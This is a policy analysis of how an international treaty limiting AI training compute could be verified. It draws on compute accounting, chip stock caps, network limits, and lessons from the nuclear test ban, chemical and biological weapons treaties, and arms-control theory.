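| A tenth of the operations were repeats | − 2.2 | From outside, repeats look like any other computation |
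| Declared and verified work | 19.9 | |
| Remainder (capacity minus verified work) | 6.0 | |

The remainder is six times the threshold, although the operator did nothing wrong.

Idle time is the easiest of the three gaps to close. Idle chips draw much less power than busy ones, so tamper-proof power meters could confirm most of the idle time.

Utilisation is more of a problem. Baker and colleagues note that it ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the hardware, the type of work and the programmers' skill. Inspectors can't be sure that 50% is the most these chips could achieve. If a better team could reach 60%, the capacity in the table would rise to 31 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the remainder to about 11 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

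Repeated operations occur because developers often throw away intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later. Scher and Thiergart give the example of an operator that declares a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP when the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. The extra 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP may all be legitimate repeats. But an operator could also pass off a secret run as repeats, and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP is enough for a run five times the threshold.

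Baker and colleagues describe three ways to keep the remainder small:

- Inspectors count the hours in which chips were active and assume that the declared work ran efficiently. Any hours beyond what an efficient operator would have needed count as unexplained. This penalises honest but inefficient operators, so the inspectors might have to help them reach the assumed standard.
- Inspectors estimate the number of operations from the chips' power draw, and the agreement caps how many of them may be repeats. Banning repeats altogether would make training considerably less efficient. The estimate is also difficult, because power draw depends on the type of operation, the clock speed and the cooling. Even the time of day affected the speed of Meta's Llama 3 training by 1 to 2%.
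- Inspectors compare the power and traffic recorded in each hour with the pattern they expect from a verified job. This fails if an operator can squeeze the job into fewer hours without changing the pattern.

Checking compliance with a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP gets harder as facilities grow. For 100,000 H100s, that is only 0.4% of a month's capacity. The entire American stock at the end of 2025 could have performed that many operations in little more than a minute, and no set of meters could account for a country's computing so precisely. A limit of 10²⁶ would be far easier to check, because inspectors would have to account for only about 60% of what the 100,000 chips could do in a month. Baker and colleagues therefore expect outside measurements to suit agreements that can tolerate sizeable errors.

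Under a strict threshold, limiting network links would be more useful than improving bookkeeping. If slow links separate the pods, a hidden run can't easily use spare time on many of them at once, so it can run little faster than it would on a single pod. Scher and Thiergart point out that this holds however inaccurate the declarations are. Inspectors would have about three months to notice a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, and wouldn't have to account for every minute of the country's computing.

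### How ready the methods are

Scher and Thiergart rated the readiness of dozens of methods. "High" means they know of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means some invention is needed, but fewer than 200 experts could probably manage it in a year. "Low" means a method is very difficult technically or politically intractable. The times in the table cover design and implementation.

| Method | Rating | Time needed |
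|---|---|---|
| Training transcripts kept by operators | High | Under 1 year |
| Re-running samples of declared work | Medium | 1–5 years |
| A data centre that both sides trust | Medium | 1–6 years |
| Sensors calibrated while inspectors see the code | High | Under 2 years |
| Telling training from inference by power draw alone | Medium | Under 1 year |
| Slow links between pods, using network equipment | High | 1–2 years |
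| Inspectors reading code | Medium | 1–2 years |
| FlexHEG devices | Medium | 2–5 years |
| Chips that refuse to perform training operations | Low | 2–15 years |
| Compute accounting | Medium | Under 1 year |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | High | Under 1 year |

These ratings reflect how easily states could introduce a method, not how much it would prove. Transcripts get the top rating because operators could start keeping them immediately, but they are only the operators' claims unless the recorded computation is re-run. The time estimates assume political will comparable to that behind the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Scher and Thiergart call this assumption very optimistic and say they have low confidence in most of the estimates.

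Baker and colleagues group the verification methods into six layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself: security features in the chip, devices that tap network traffic, sensors combined with re-running computations, whistleblower programmes, interviews, and national intelligence. They consider the last three, which rely on people, usable at short notice. They expect that states could get around the first three, which are technical, until research makes substantial progress. As of early 2025, they found that most of the open problems were receiving little or no work. Grants for FlexHEG research came to $4.1 million in 2024.

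Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could do so after five years of serious effort. The two main parts of the system they have in mind are purpose-built verification hardware in data centres and a jointly verified data centre that can run checks without revealing secrets.

The three reports broadly agree, but they are not independent because they share authors. Scher also co-wrote the Oxford report, as did Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the report by Baker and colleagues. There is also little evidence from working systems. Baker and colleagues mention a limited, open-source version of signed workload certificates. They also describe a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute ran confidential safety tests with the AI developer Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software. Neither was a trial against a government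 that physically controls the chips and has billions of dollars to spend on cheating.

### The Threshold Test Ban Treaty

States have set a numerical limit on an activity before, and compliance was hard to measure. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned underground nuclear tests with yields above 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

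At first each side relied on its own seismometers. They recorded the size of the shock, and analysts estimated the yield from it, much as inspectors might estimate FLOP from power draw. The relationship between shock and yield depended on the rock, and the Americans knew it best for their own test site in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens the waves. The rock beneath the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan is older and colder and carries the waves better, so a permitted Soviet test could appear to exceed the limit. Early estimates were uncertain by about a factor of two, so a test measured at 150 kilotons might have been anywhere from 75 to 300.

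The negotiators had foreseen part of this problem, so the two governments agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. They also agreed to exchange geological data and the yields of past explosions so that each could calibrate its instruments. But the exchange was to follow ratification, and the US Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990. During the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, while many seismologists thought the tests were within the limit.

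In 1988 the two governments ran a joint experiment in which Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada and American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. Besides seismometers, the Americans used a cable buried close to the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the rate at which the cable shortens gives the yield to within about 30%. A 1990 protocol gave each side the right to take such measurements on the other's territory for any test planned above 50 kilotons. The treaty took effect that December, sixteen years after it was signed and seven weeks after the Soviet Union's last nuclear test.

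Calibrating sensors on a known AI job would serve the same purpose as the joint experiment, and, as with the cable, an instrument close to the source can settle disputes that distant ones can't. An AI agreement might also need a similar tolerance for slight breaches. However, a large nuclear explosion shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away, so each side could get a rough estimate of the other's tests without any access. A training run produces no comparable signal, so inspectors would need to be inside the data centres from the first day.

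## How the chemical and biological weapons treaties ban by purpose

The biological and chemical weapons treaties forbid materials according to what a state intends to do with them, a rule lawyers call the general purpose criterion. A limit on size, such as 150 kilotons or 10²⁴ FLOP, applies whatever the purpose of the activity. Negotiators could not write these treaties that way because many of the dangerous materials also have ordinary uses, some on a very large scale. Phosgene, for example, caused most of the gas deaths among soldiers in the First World War, and factories now use millions of tonnes of it a year to make plastics.

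### The wording of the two treaties

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 restricts germs and toxins by purpose, without naming any germs. Article I, as reprinted by the National Academies, forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification for" protective or other peaceful purposes. A second clause bans weapons and equipment designed to use them for hostile purposes.

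Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, treats every toxic chemical, and every ingredient for making one, as a chemical weapon unless the state intends it for a permitted purpose. The exception holds only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes", in the text published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty. The permitted purposes are law enforcement, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that don't depend on a chemical's toxicity, and peaceful uses such as farming and medicine.

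Inspectors cannot observe intentions, but they can check whether the amount and type of material fit its stated purpose. A laboratory that tests gas masks could plausibly need a few grams of sarin for research, but it could not justify twenty tonnes. The type of material can be equally strong evidence, since such a laboratory has no use for artillery shells filled with sarin.

A major advantage of banning by purpose is that it covers unlisted weapons. In 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok, a nerve agent from a family that the treaty's lists did not yet include. The members added these agents only in 2020, but the treaty already banned using them to poison people. Chlorine is still on none of the lists, and waterworks everywhere use it, but it counted as a chemical weapon when Syrian helicopters dropped it on towns.

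The disadvantage is that states argue about which purposes are permitted. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre to end a hostage crisis, and more than 120 hostages died. Russia could point to the Chemical Weapons Convention's exception for law enforcement. Only in 2021 did the treaty's members vote that spraying such drugs is inconsistent with that exception. An AI agreement that permitted "safety research" or "defensive" training would invite similar disputes, and AI could advance a great deal before they were resolved.

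### How inspectors check a purpose

The chemical treaty sets extra rules for the chemicals that worry its members most, which it sorts into three lists called schedules. Schedule 1 covers toxic chemicals that have little or no peaceful use and that states developed or used mainly as weapons, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a handbook for student delegates. Schedules 2 and 3 cover chemicals with more civilian uses. A state's duties to report and to admit inspectors depend on the schedule and the amount. The table gives the main thresholds from the verification annex in the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*.

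| Category | Example | Declaration required above | Routine inspection above | Notice | Longest visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | 100 g (no minimum at the state's main facility) | Same | Case by case | Case by case |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
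| Other organic chemicals | Acetone | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

The amounts are per site per year. Some Schedule 2 chemicals have much lower thresholds, down to one kilogram. States report planned activities as well as past ones. For instance, the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Act Annual Report 2025* records that Britain sent the OPCW its 2026 plans for Schedule 1 facilities in August 2025.

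The treaty also caps each state's stocks of Schedule 1 chemicals, so it combines the two approaches considered for chips, a limit on stocks and a restriction on use. A state may hold no more than one tonne of these chemicals in total, and may acquire no more than one tonne in a year, even for permitted purposes. Half a tonne of sarin is illegal if it is meant for an attack, and two tonnes are illegal even if they are meant for testing gas masks.

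A state that makes Schedule 1 chemicals must make nearly all of them at a single small facility. No reaction vessel there may hold more than 100 litres, the vessels larger than 5 litres may hold no more than 500 litres in total, and the production lines may not be built to run continuously. These rules limit how much the state could secretly make between inspections, and inspectors can check compliance by examining the equipment. At the few other sites that may make these chemicals, inspectors apply the purpose test directly, verifying that the amounts are "consistent with needs for the declared purpose" and that nobody diverts the chemicals.

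The ceiling can be this low because almost no one needs sarin. One tonne is ample for a country's research but very little for a war. Armies used more than 100,000 tonnes of gas between 1914 and 1918. The treaty does not cap phosgene, because any cap would either shut down plastics factories or leave room for a large arsenal. For phosgene and acetone, inspectors mainly check that the plant matches its declaration and isn't making anything on Schedule 1. They may take samples and, if the host state agrees, look at records.

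Inspectors also visit rarely. For plants in the last two rows of the table, a country receives at most three inspections a year plus 5% of its number of sites, and never more than 20. In a country with a thousand such plants, the average plant would be inspected once in fifty years. India received the maximum of 20 in both 2014 and 2017, according to NACWC, the Indian authority for the treaty. Worldwide, the OPCW met its target of 200 industry inspections in 2024, according to UNODA, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs.

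A member that suspects a violation can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The accused state learns the location as little as 12 hours before the inspectors arrive, and then has up to 36 hours to bring them to the site's perimeter. During the inspection, it may cover equipment or restrict access to protect secrets unrelated to the accusation.

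No state has ever asked for a challenge inspection. According to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), members have instead asked for ad hoc missions, including to Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Germany and Britain. Governments may fear that a search that finds nothing would embarrass them and provoke a counter-demand. Many have not made even the routine preparations for an inspection. By May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had yet to name an airport or other point of entry for inspectors, and 107 had supplied no information about radio frequencies.

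### Declared and undeclared stocks

By 2023, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents they had declared, and inspectors had observed the destruction. But observing the destruction of a declared stockpile doesn't show inspectors whether the state declared everything it had.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus. Within a year its declared stock was gone. In 2017 its air force used sarin again, in two attacks on the town of Ltamenah. *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021), a post on the Arab politics blog Al-Bab, concludes that the government had either hidden some of its sarin or made more.

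OPCW experts had questioned the Syrian declaration from the start. For eleven years they kept finding gaps and discrepancies and got few convincing answers, according to the OPCW's *Annual UNSG Report on Measures to Prevent Terrorists from Acquiring Weapons* (2026). That changed only when rebels overthrew the government in December 2024 and the new authorities let inspectors visit undeclared sites and question former officials. In January 2026 inspectors reached a military base with undeclared items. The OPCW (2026) had warned that some of these items might count as chemical weapons.

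In June 2026 Syria added facilities, munitions and storage sites to its declaration, thirteen years late, but 19 of the 26 open questions were still unresolved at the end of that month, according to SNHR, a Syrian human rights organisation. In July the OPCW restored Syria's voting rights and approved a plan to destroy some of the newly declared stock, including ingredients for a nerve agent (Associated Press, in Hiru News, *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights*).

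A register of AI chips would have the same weakness. Syria was a small, poor country in a civil war, several intelligence services were watching it, and inspectors were regularly in its capital. The full truth about its chemical weapons still did not come out until the government fell.

### A ban without inspectors

The biological treaty has no schedules, no mandatory declarations of stocks and no inspectors. According to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, the treaty has 189 member states, and one that suspects another can request consultations or ask the UN Security Council to investigate. The suspect or an ally may have a veto there. Russia made the first request for a Security Council investigation in 2022, about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for it.

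The Soviet Union began the largest violation almost as soon as it signed the treaty. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that posed as a civilian drug company and employed tens of thousands of people. One of its plants, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, had ten fermenters of 20,000 litres each. Ken Alibek, the plant's former director, said it could have produced about 300 tonnes of anthrax a year in wartime. No vaccine programme needs anything like that much, so an inspector would have seen at once that the plant failed the treaty's test of quantity, but no foreigner had the right to inspect it.

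In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the truth and asked for consultations, without result. In 1991, after a senior scientist had defected, British and American experts toured several Biopreparat institutes. Their hosts offered innocent explanations for everything, but the experts left convinced they had seen a weapons programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992, but Russia never opened its military biological sites to foreign inspectors.

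From 1995 the treaty's members negotiated a protocol that would have introduced declarations, routine visits and investigations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories. That December, the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the members suspended their review conference without a result. An article in War on the Rocks also mentions disputes over export controls and the difficulty of inspecting biological equipment, since a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or anthrax and the factory around it may be full of legitimate trade secrets.

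The general purpose criterion itself caused some of the difficulty, because it permits "protective" purposes. American officials built a small germ factory in Nevada from commercially available equipment to find out whether terrorists could do the same. The project, which became public in September 2001, produced harmless relatives of anthrax. The US government considered it defensive research and therefore legal, but a foreign inspector who found the same plant in another country would have seen a secret germ factory.

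In 2022 the members set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, including its verification. Two years later the group failed to agree even on a modest package of advisory bodies. Writing in CBW Magazine (2025), an Indian journal on chemical and biological weapons, Malcolm Dando and Simon Whitby thought the treaty was unlikely to be strengthened soon, and that strengthening it would require declarations, visits and inspections like those of the chemical treaty. For now, the closest equivalent to an inspectorate is a roster of experts whom the UN Secretary-General can send to investigate an alleged attack. They practised in Berlin in 2022 with a fictitious outbreak of plague, an exercise described in another issue of CBW Magazine (2025). Because the experts investigate alleged use, they are unlikely to catch a state that only makes and stores biological weapons.

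UN inspectors once applied the test of quantity to a biological programme, and it worked. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council gave them sweeping powers in Iraq, which denied ever having made biological weapons. They learned from suppliers' records that in 1988 alone Iraq had imported 39 tonnes of growth medium, the broth in which laboratories grow bacteria. Iraqi officials said it was for diagnosing patients. But the country's hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, and they would have bought it in small packets, because the medium spoils once its container is opened. Iraq had ordered drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. The inspectors could not find 17 tonnes of the medium, and in July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin.

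### Chips, chemicals and germs

In one respect, this kind of test suits chips far better than germs, because chips do not reproduce. A state with 10,000 chips will still have 10,000 next month unless it gets more from a factory or a smuggler. A bacterium that divides every half hour could in theory have about 280 trillion descendants after a day. A state can therefore turn a legal vial in a freezer into an illegal stock within weeks, so the size of its collection today is poor evidence of what it will have next month.

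A switch to banned use is also harder to detect with chips than with chemical or biological facilities. A pesticide plant needs different equipment and safety systems before it can make nerve agents, and the work leaves residues. For ten years after a former weapons factory converts to civilian production, the chemical treaty lets inspectors enter at any time, take samples from any area, and test them for nerve agents and their breakdown products. An AI chip can switch from answering customers to training a forbidden model in minutes, and the only traces left afterward are the operator's own records.

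This would make challenge inspections much less useful. The chemical treaty's timetable allows up to 48 hours between the notice and the inspectors' arrival at the perimeter. In that time, 100,000 H100s could perform about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough for seventeen training runs at Scher and colleagues' upper threshold. More likely, the operator would use the two days to stop the forbidden run and copy the weights to a disk. A challenge inspection could still reveal a hidden building full of chips, because nobody can empty a large data centre in two days without being seen from space. But to find out what the chips had been doing, inspectors would need the logs and sensors of a workload verification system that was already in place.

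The chemical treaty may also have succeeded partly because chemical weapons are not very useful. Lamberth and Scharre compare them with nuclear weapons, which cause far more suffering but which states have not managed to abolish. They conclude that arms control works most often for weapons of limited military value. By that measure, a ban on training powerful AI models would be hard to achieve, because the governments and companies it would bind expect enormous advantages from that training.

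### How many chips a purpose justifies

An AI treaty could use the wording of Article II almost unchanged and allow a state only as many chips as its declared, permitted purposes require. Inspectors would then have to estimate how many chips those purposes require, as inspectors in Iraq used the number of hospital beds to estimate how many kilograms of growth medium the country needed.

An imaginary state declares 1 million H100-equivalents and says it uses all of them for inference. Its companies and ministries process 20 trillion tokens a day with a model of 100 billion weights. As a rule of thumb, each token takes two operations per weight, or 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP. Chip utilisation is often lower in inference than in training. At 20% utilisation, an H100 processes about 2,000 tokens a second, or 170 million a day.

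| Item | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Average demand, 20 trillion tokens a day | 116,000 |
| Extra chips for the busiest hours, at twice the average | + 116,000 |
| Spares and repairs, 10% | + 23,000 |
| Stock that the declared purpose justifies | 255,000 |
| Declared stock | 1,000,000 |
| Unexplained | 745,000 |

The declared purpose accounts for about a quarter of the stock. An inspector would have good reason to ask what the remaining 745,000 chips were for, since at the 50% utilisation assumed for training, they could repeat Grok 4's training run in about eight days.

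The state might reply that its engineers are inexperienced and their software achieves a utilisation of only 5%. At that rate the same demand would need 1.02 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than the state has. Inspectors couldn't simply dismiss this, because utilisation does vary that much between operators. A fourfold excess of chips could therefore be due to a secret training programme or to bad software. Iraq, by contrast, had bought about 200 times as much growth medium as its hospitals used in a year, which was too much to blame on wasteful laboratories.

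Negotiators could remove this excuse by setting a standard number of tokens per second for each type of chip and size of model. A state that fell short of the standard would have to improve its software or send its customers abroad. The standard would need frequent revision.

The declared demand may be false too. A chemical company that claims to need 500 tonnes of phosgene to make plastic has to show inspectors the plastic. For AI chips, inspectors could compare the declared demand with customers' bills and with the traffic leaving the data centres. But a government that runs AI agents for its own research has no customers, and most of the agents' output never leaves the building, so it could declare almost any demand.

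Even with honest declarations, a state could misuse the chips it had justified. In the example, 116,000 of them are needed only at the busiest hours and are mostly idle at night. Together they could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in less than two and a half hours. The one-tonne ceiling on Schedule 1 chemicals works because researchers need far less than an army does. A ceiling on chips would not work the same way, at least under a strict training threshold, because this state needs 255,000 chips for ordinary services and a forbidden run takes only 1,000. Counting could expose a state that had far too many chips, but no limit would allow the permitted work and still prevent a forbidden run.

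The word "types" in the two treaties may be more useful for a chip agreement than "quantities". Iraq's purchases of growth medium were suspicious because they came in 100-kilogram drums, which hospitals don't buy. Fast links throughout a data centre that supposedly runs only inference would be just as suspicious, regardless of how many tokens the operator claimed to serve.

A treaty could go further and copy the rule about the single small-scale facility. Each state would carry out all its larger permitted training runs at one site, where the number of chips would be fixed and inspectors would always be present. Its other data centres would have only the slow links that inference needs. Fast links outside that site would then violate the treaty, and nobody would have to prove what the state meant to do with them.

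## What each kind of check reveals to the other side

Inspectors stationed at a country's main training site would learn whether the country was keeping to the treaty, but also how many chips it has there, how often they break down, and perhaps how its best models work. Some political scientists think the fear of giving away such information is the main reason arms control so often fails. How much inspectors would learn depends on whether the treaty caps chip stocks or restricts chip use.

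### The trade-off between transparency and security

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states refuse to give inspectors unlimited access because inspectors with enough access to confirm compliance also find out where a country is weak. This would help explain why rivals rarely agree to arm less, even though they could then settle their disputes on the same terms for less money. Armed forces took about 2.2% of the world's output in 2016. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, but a state could dispel that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere.

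In their mathematical model, one state might arm secretly and another monitors it. The monitoring state rewards its rival for not arming and withdraws the reward if it discovers cheating. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, cheating doesn't pay as long as

*[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k*

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within a given period, and τ is the chance that inspectors detect one that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the agreement can offer, G is the benefit of having the new weapon, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

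Suppose S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1. If a secret effort has a 10% chance of success, inspectors need at least a 33% chance of detecting it. If the chance of success is 20%, they need about 88%. Limits that can be broken quickly therefore require much closer monitoring. A forbidden training run on existing chips might take days, whereas a battleship took years to build.

The model's other condition sets a maximum on openness. Above it, the monitoring state gains more by using what it learns to attack or arm itself than by keeping the agreement. A deal is possible only if this maximum is at least as high as the minimum openness needed to deter cheating. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, there would be no maximum, and in the model a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

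Coe and Vaynman's clearest example is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. To verify that Saddam Hussein had given up his banned weapons, UN inspectors needed access to his palaces and to the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes. But he lived in the palaces, and the same office protected him from assassins. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed inspections mostly at these sites. American officials took this as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, although it had suspended its programmes by 1996.

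Between the world wars, the naval powers could limit battleships without inspectors because spies and reporters could see the ships being built. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspections, which Britain refused. The Admiralty feared inspectors would discover that some British stocks of war material had fallen to a "dangerously low level".

The INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how changing the inspections can make an agreement possible. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of any missile-related site at any time. It then decided it couldn't accept its own proposal, because Soviet inspectors would have had the same access to American factories. Later it proposed access to a single production plant, with a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted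 ones.

The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but the trade-off didn't necessarily cause all of it, since other obstacles were present too. *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg 2025) offers a simpler explanation, that meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States wants to preserve the existing order and its rivals want to upset it. Coe and Vaynman's model already assumes that the two sides want different things, and even a state that wants to upset the order can save money by not racing. The INF Treaty doesn't settle the argument, because Mikhail Gorbachev came to power between the two rounds of talks and changed both Soviet aims and Soviet views on inspection.

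### Which technologies are hardest to limit

Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), use two variables to explain which technologies make the trade-off worst. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when distinguishability is low, and that closer inspection exposes more secrets when integration is high.

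| Military and civilian uses | Range of uses | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrow | Long-range missiles since 1970 | Limits, at first checked by satellite |
| Hard to tell apart | Narrow | Nuclear technology | Limits with intrusive inspections |
| Easy to tell apart | Wide | Warships, aircraft | Limits checked by spying or restricted inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Wide | Cyber weapons, satellites since 1970 | Almost no agreements |

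Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination the "dead zone". They studied 24 weapon technologies, which gave 29 cases because some technologies changed category over time. They rate 23 cases as strongly supporting the theory, one as moderately supporting it and five as neutral. Five cases fall in the dead zone, and the only agreement among them is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

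Satellites are a good test of the theory because they moved from one category to another. In 1967 the superpowers agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit and relied on their own intelligence to verify compliance. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and armed forces used satellites for much more than nuclear missions. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. In a 1984 report to Congress, the Reagan administration gave both reasons the theory predicts. It said that it could not verify a comprehensive ban, because spacecraft built for other missions could serve as weapons, and that inspections might disclose too much about American satellites.

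The rest of the evidence is weaker. Vaynman and Volpe rated the cases themselves, and five is a small number to base a rule on. For motor vehicles, one of the five, they record only that no agreement exists, which is weak evidence if nobody tried to make one. They left out components such as microprocessors, partly because states had gained little from limiting them, so the cases don't include AI chips.

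They expect insurmountable obstacles to checking AI in general. A system's purpose may be visible only in its code, which governments won't want to show rivals. They suggest regulating how states use AI instead of what AI they possess, although other states could then respond only after the harm was done.

A stock cap avoids part of this problem. It counts every AI chip regardless of use, so inspectors need to tell AI chips from other processors but not military computing from civilian. In Vaynman and Volpe's scheme, this puts a stock cap in the same category as limits on warships. A use limit falls in the dead zone, because the same chips in the same building can do both permitted and forbidden work.

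The drawback of a stock cap is that it also restricts harmless uses. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from between the world wars. The great powers could have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles. This would have been easier to check than a ban on military ones, but it would have deprived their economies of cars and lorries.

### What inspectors would learn about chips

The table lists the main checks in rough order of how much they reveal.

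| Check | What inspectors see | What the other side could also learn |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and customs records | Numbers and models of chips | Total capacity, suppliers, pace of expansion |
| Visits to count chips | Buildings, racks, serial numbers | Locations, power supply, cooling, spare capacity |
| Slow links between pods | Cables and switches | Network layout, which sites could train large models |
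| Power and traffic sensors | Activity over time | When large runs start, stop and fail |
| Job logs | Size and type of each job | Research schedules, customers, amount of military work |
| Re-running jobs or reading code | Code, data and weights, unless a trusted system shields them | Model designs and training methods |

A stock cap mainly needs the first two checks, while a use limit also needs at least some of the others and so would usually reveal more about any given site. But a stock cap could take inspectors to more sites. Under a training threshold, inspectors might ignore a cluster of 50 chips on a naval base, because 50 H100s would need more than seven months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Under a stock cap, those chips count, because a thousand such clusters would hold 50,000 chips.

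Even a simple count could harm the country being counted. Rivals could use a list of its data centres to target them with sabotage or missiles. A country with fewer chips than its rivals believe would also lose the advantage of being overestimated, as Britain feared with its stocks of war material. China has a particular reason to object, because Washington would learn from an accurate count how many chips smugglers had brought in, and therefore which US export controls were failing.

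Governments can avoid some of this exposure. Harack and colleagues advise them to keep AI data centres away from other sensitive equipment, such as advanced military hardware, so that visiting inspectors see less of it. They also propose research into data centres built in containers, which armed forces could move to secret locations while monitoring continued.

### Warning of large training runs

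An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks considers a modest agreement between the United States and China. Each would declare in advance any training run above a set number of FLOP and let the other side monitor it, but neither would have to stop its runs. The purpose is to reduce surprise, which both might want if neither expects a small lead to last. A country that expected its lead to become permanent would have little reason to join.

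Operators would keep records that show any tampering. A joint secretariat would compare these with chip inventories and ask for access to a site if they didn't match. Even for this limited purpose, the secretariat might need to know how the chips are connected, how heavily they are used and what they are running. That information could show how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work.

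The paper proposes a requirement called "filterability". The monitoring system would have to separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected country would have to be able to check what the inspectors had collected, kept and passed on. A promise by inspectors to ignore what they don't need would not be enough. The paper calls it conjecture that this can work against a hostile government.

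Better analysis makes the problem harder, because software that can detect a forbidden run can also be used to learn other things from the same data. Suppose a site has declared 100,000 H100s, and its power meter shows a steady heavy load for 60 days and then a sudden drop. A run the size of Grok 4's would take about that long on those chips, so a rival could guess, without seeing any code, that the site had just finished a model on that scale. The rival could also store the readings and analyse them years later with better software. Meanwhile, the agreement's opponents at home could cite any remaining uncertainty to demand more access.

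This argument is plausible but comes with no measurements to support it. Better analysis could also let inspectors collect less data. If hourly power readings became as informative as readings taken every second used to be, a treaty could require only hourly ones. The inspected country would still have to guess how good its rival's software was and how good it would become.

### Three inspections or seven

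The same article uses a dispute over nuclear tests to show that engineers can't decide how much uncertainty is acceptable. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all tests. Seismometer readings couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three visits a year, but the United States wanted seven.

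Neither number came from a seismologist, and seismology couldn't have supplied one. In an invented example, 50 suspicious tremors occur in a year and ten of them are secret tests. If inspectors choose sites at random and always recognise a test, three visits have a 50% chance of exposing at least one, and seven have an 81% chance. If only one of the tremors is a test, the chances are 6% and 14%. Whether any of these chances is high enough depends on how much a secret test would help the Soviet Union and how much its leaders feared exposure, which seismology can't measure.

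The two sides also disagreed about how to conduct the visits and how to word the treaty. The treaty they signed that August left out underground tests and banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which neither side needed inspectors on the other's territory to verify.

Negotiators on AI would face the same kind of choice when deciding how many segments of a training run to check or how much unexplained computation to tolerate. Engineers could tell them the odds of detection for each option, but not which odds are good enough. If the two sides couldn't agree, they might do what negotiators did in 1963 and drop the part that needs intrusive checks. For AI, that would probably leave a count of chips with no rule on how they are used.

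### Answers without the secrets

The missile sensor suggests another way out, which is to build equipment that answers one question and reveals nothing else. Harack and colleagues describe how this might work for AI:

1. Hardware in the operator's data centre calculates a short string of characters, called a cryptographic commitment, from the code and data of each job. The string doesn't reveal the data, but anyone who later receives the data can check that it is the same.
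2. The operator sends the data in encrypted form to a neutral data centre that both governments have built and secured together.
3. Computers there confirm that the data match the commitment and test whether the job broke the rules.
4. Only the result leaves the building.

The inspecting state could keep its tests secret too, which would make it harder for the operator to prepare for them.

The commitments could come from security features that some leading AI chips already have, or from new devices in the data centre's network. The first option requires each government to trust the chips, but a state can't rule out a hidden back door in chips its rival made, because nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. The network devices don't need the most advanced manufacturing, so the two governments could produce them together in an older factory.

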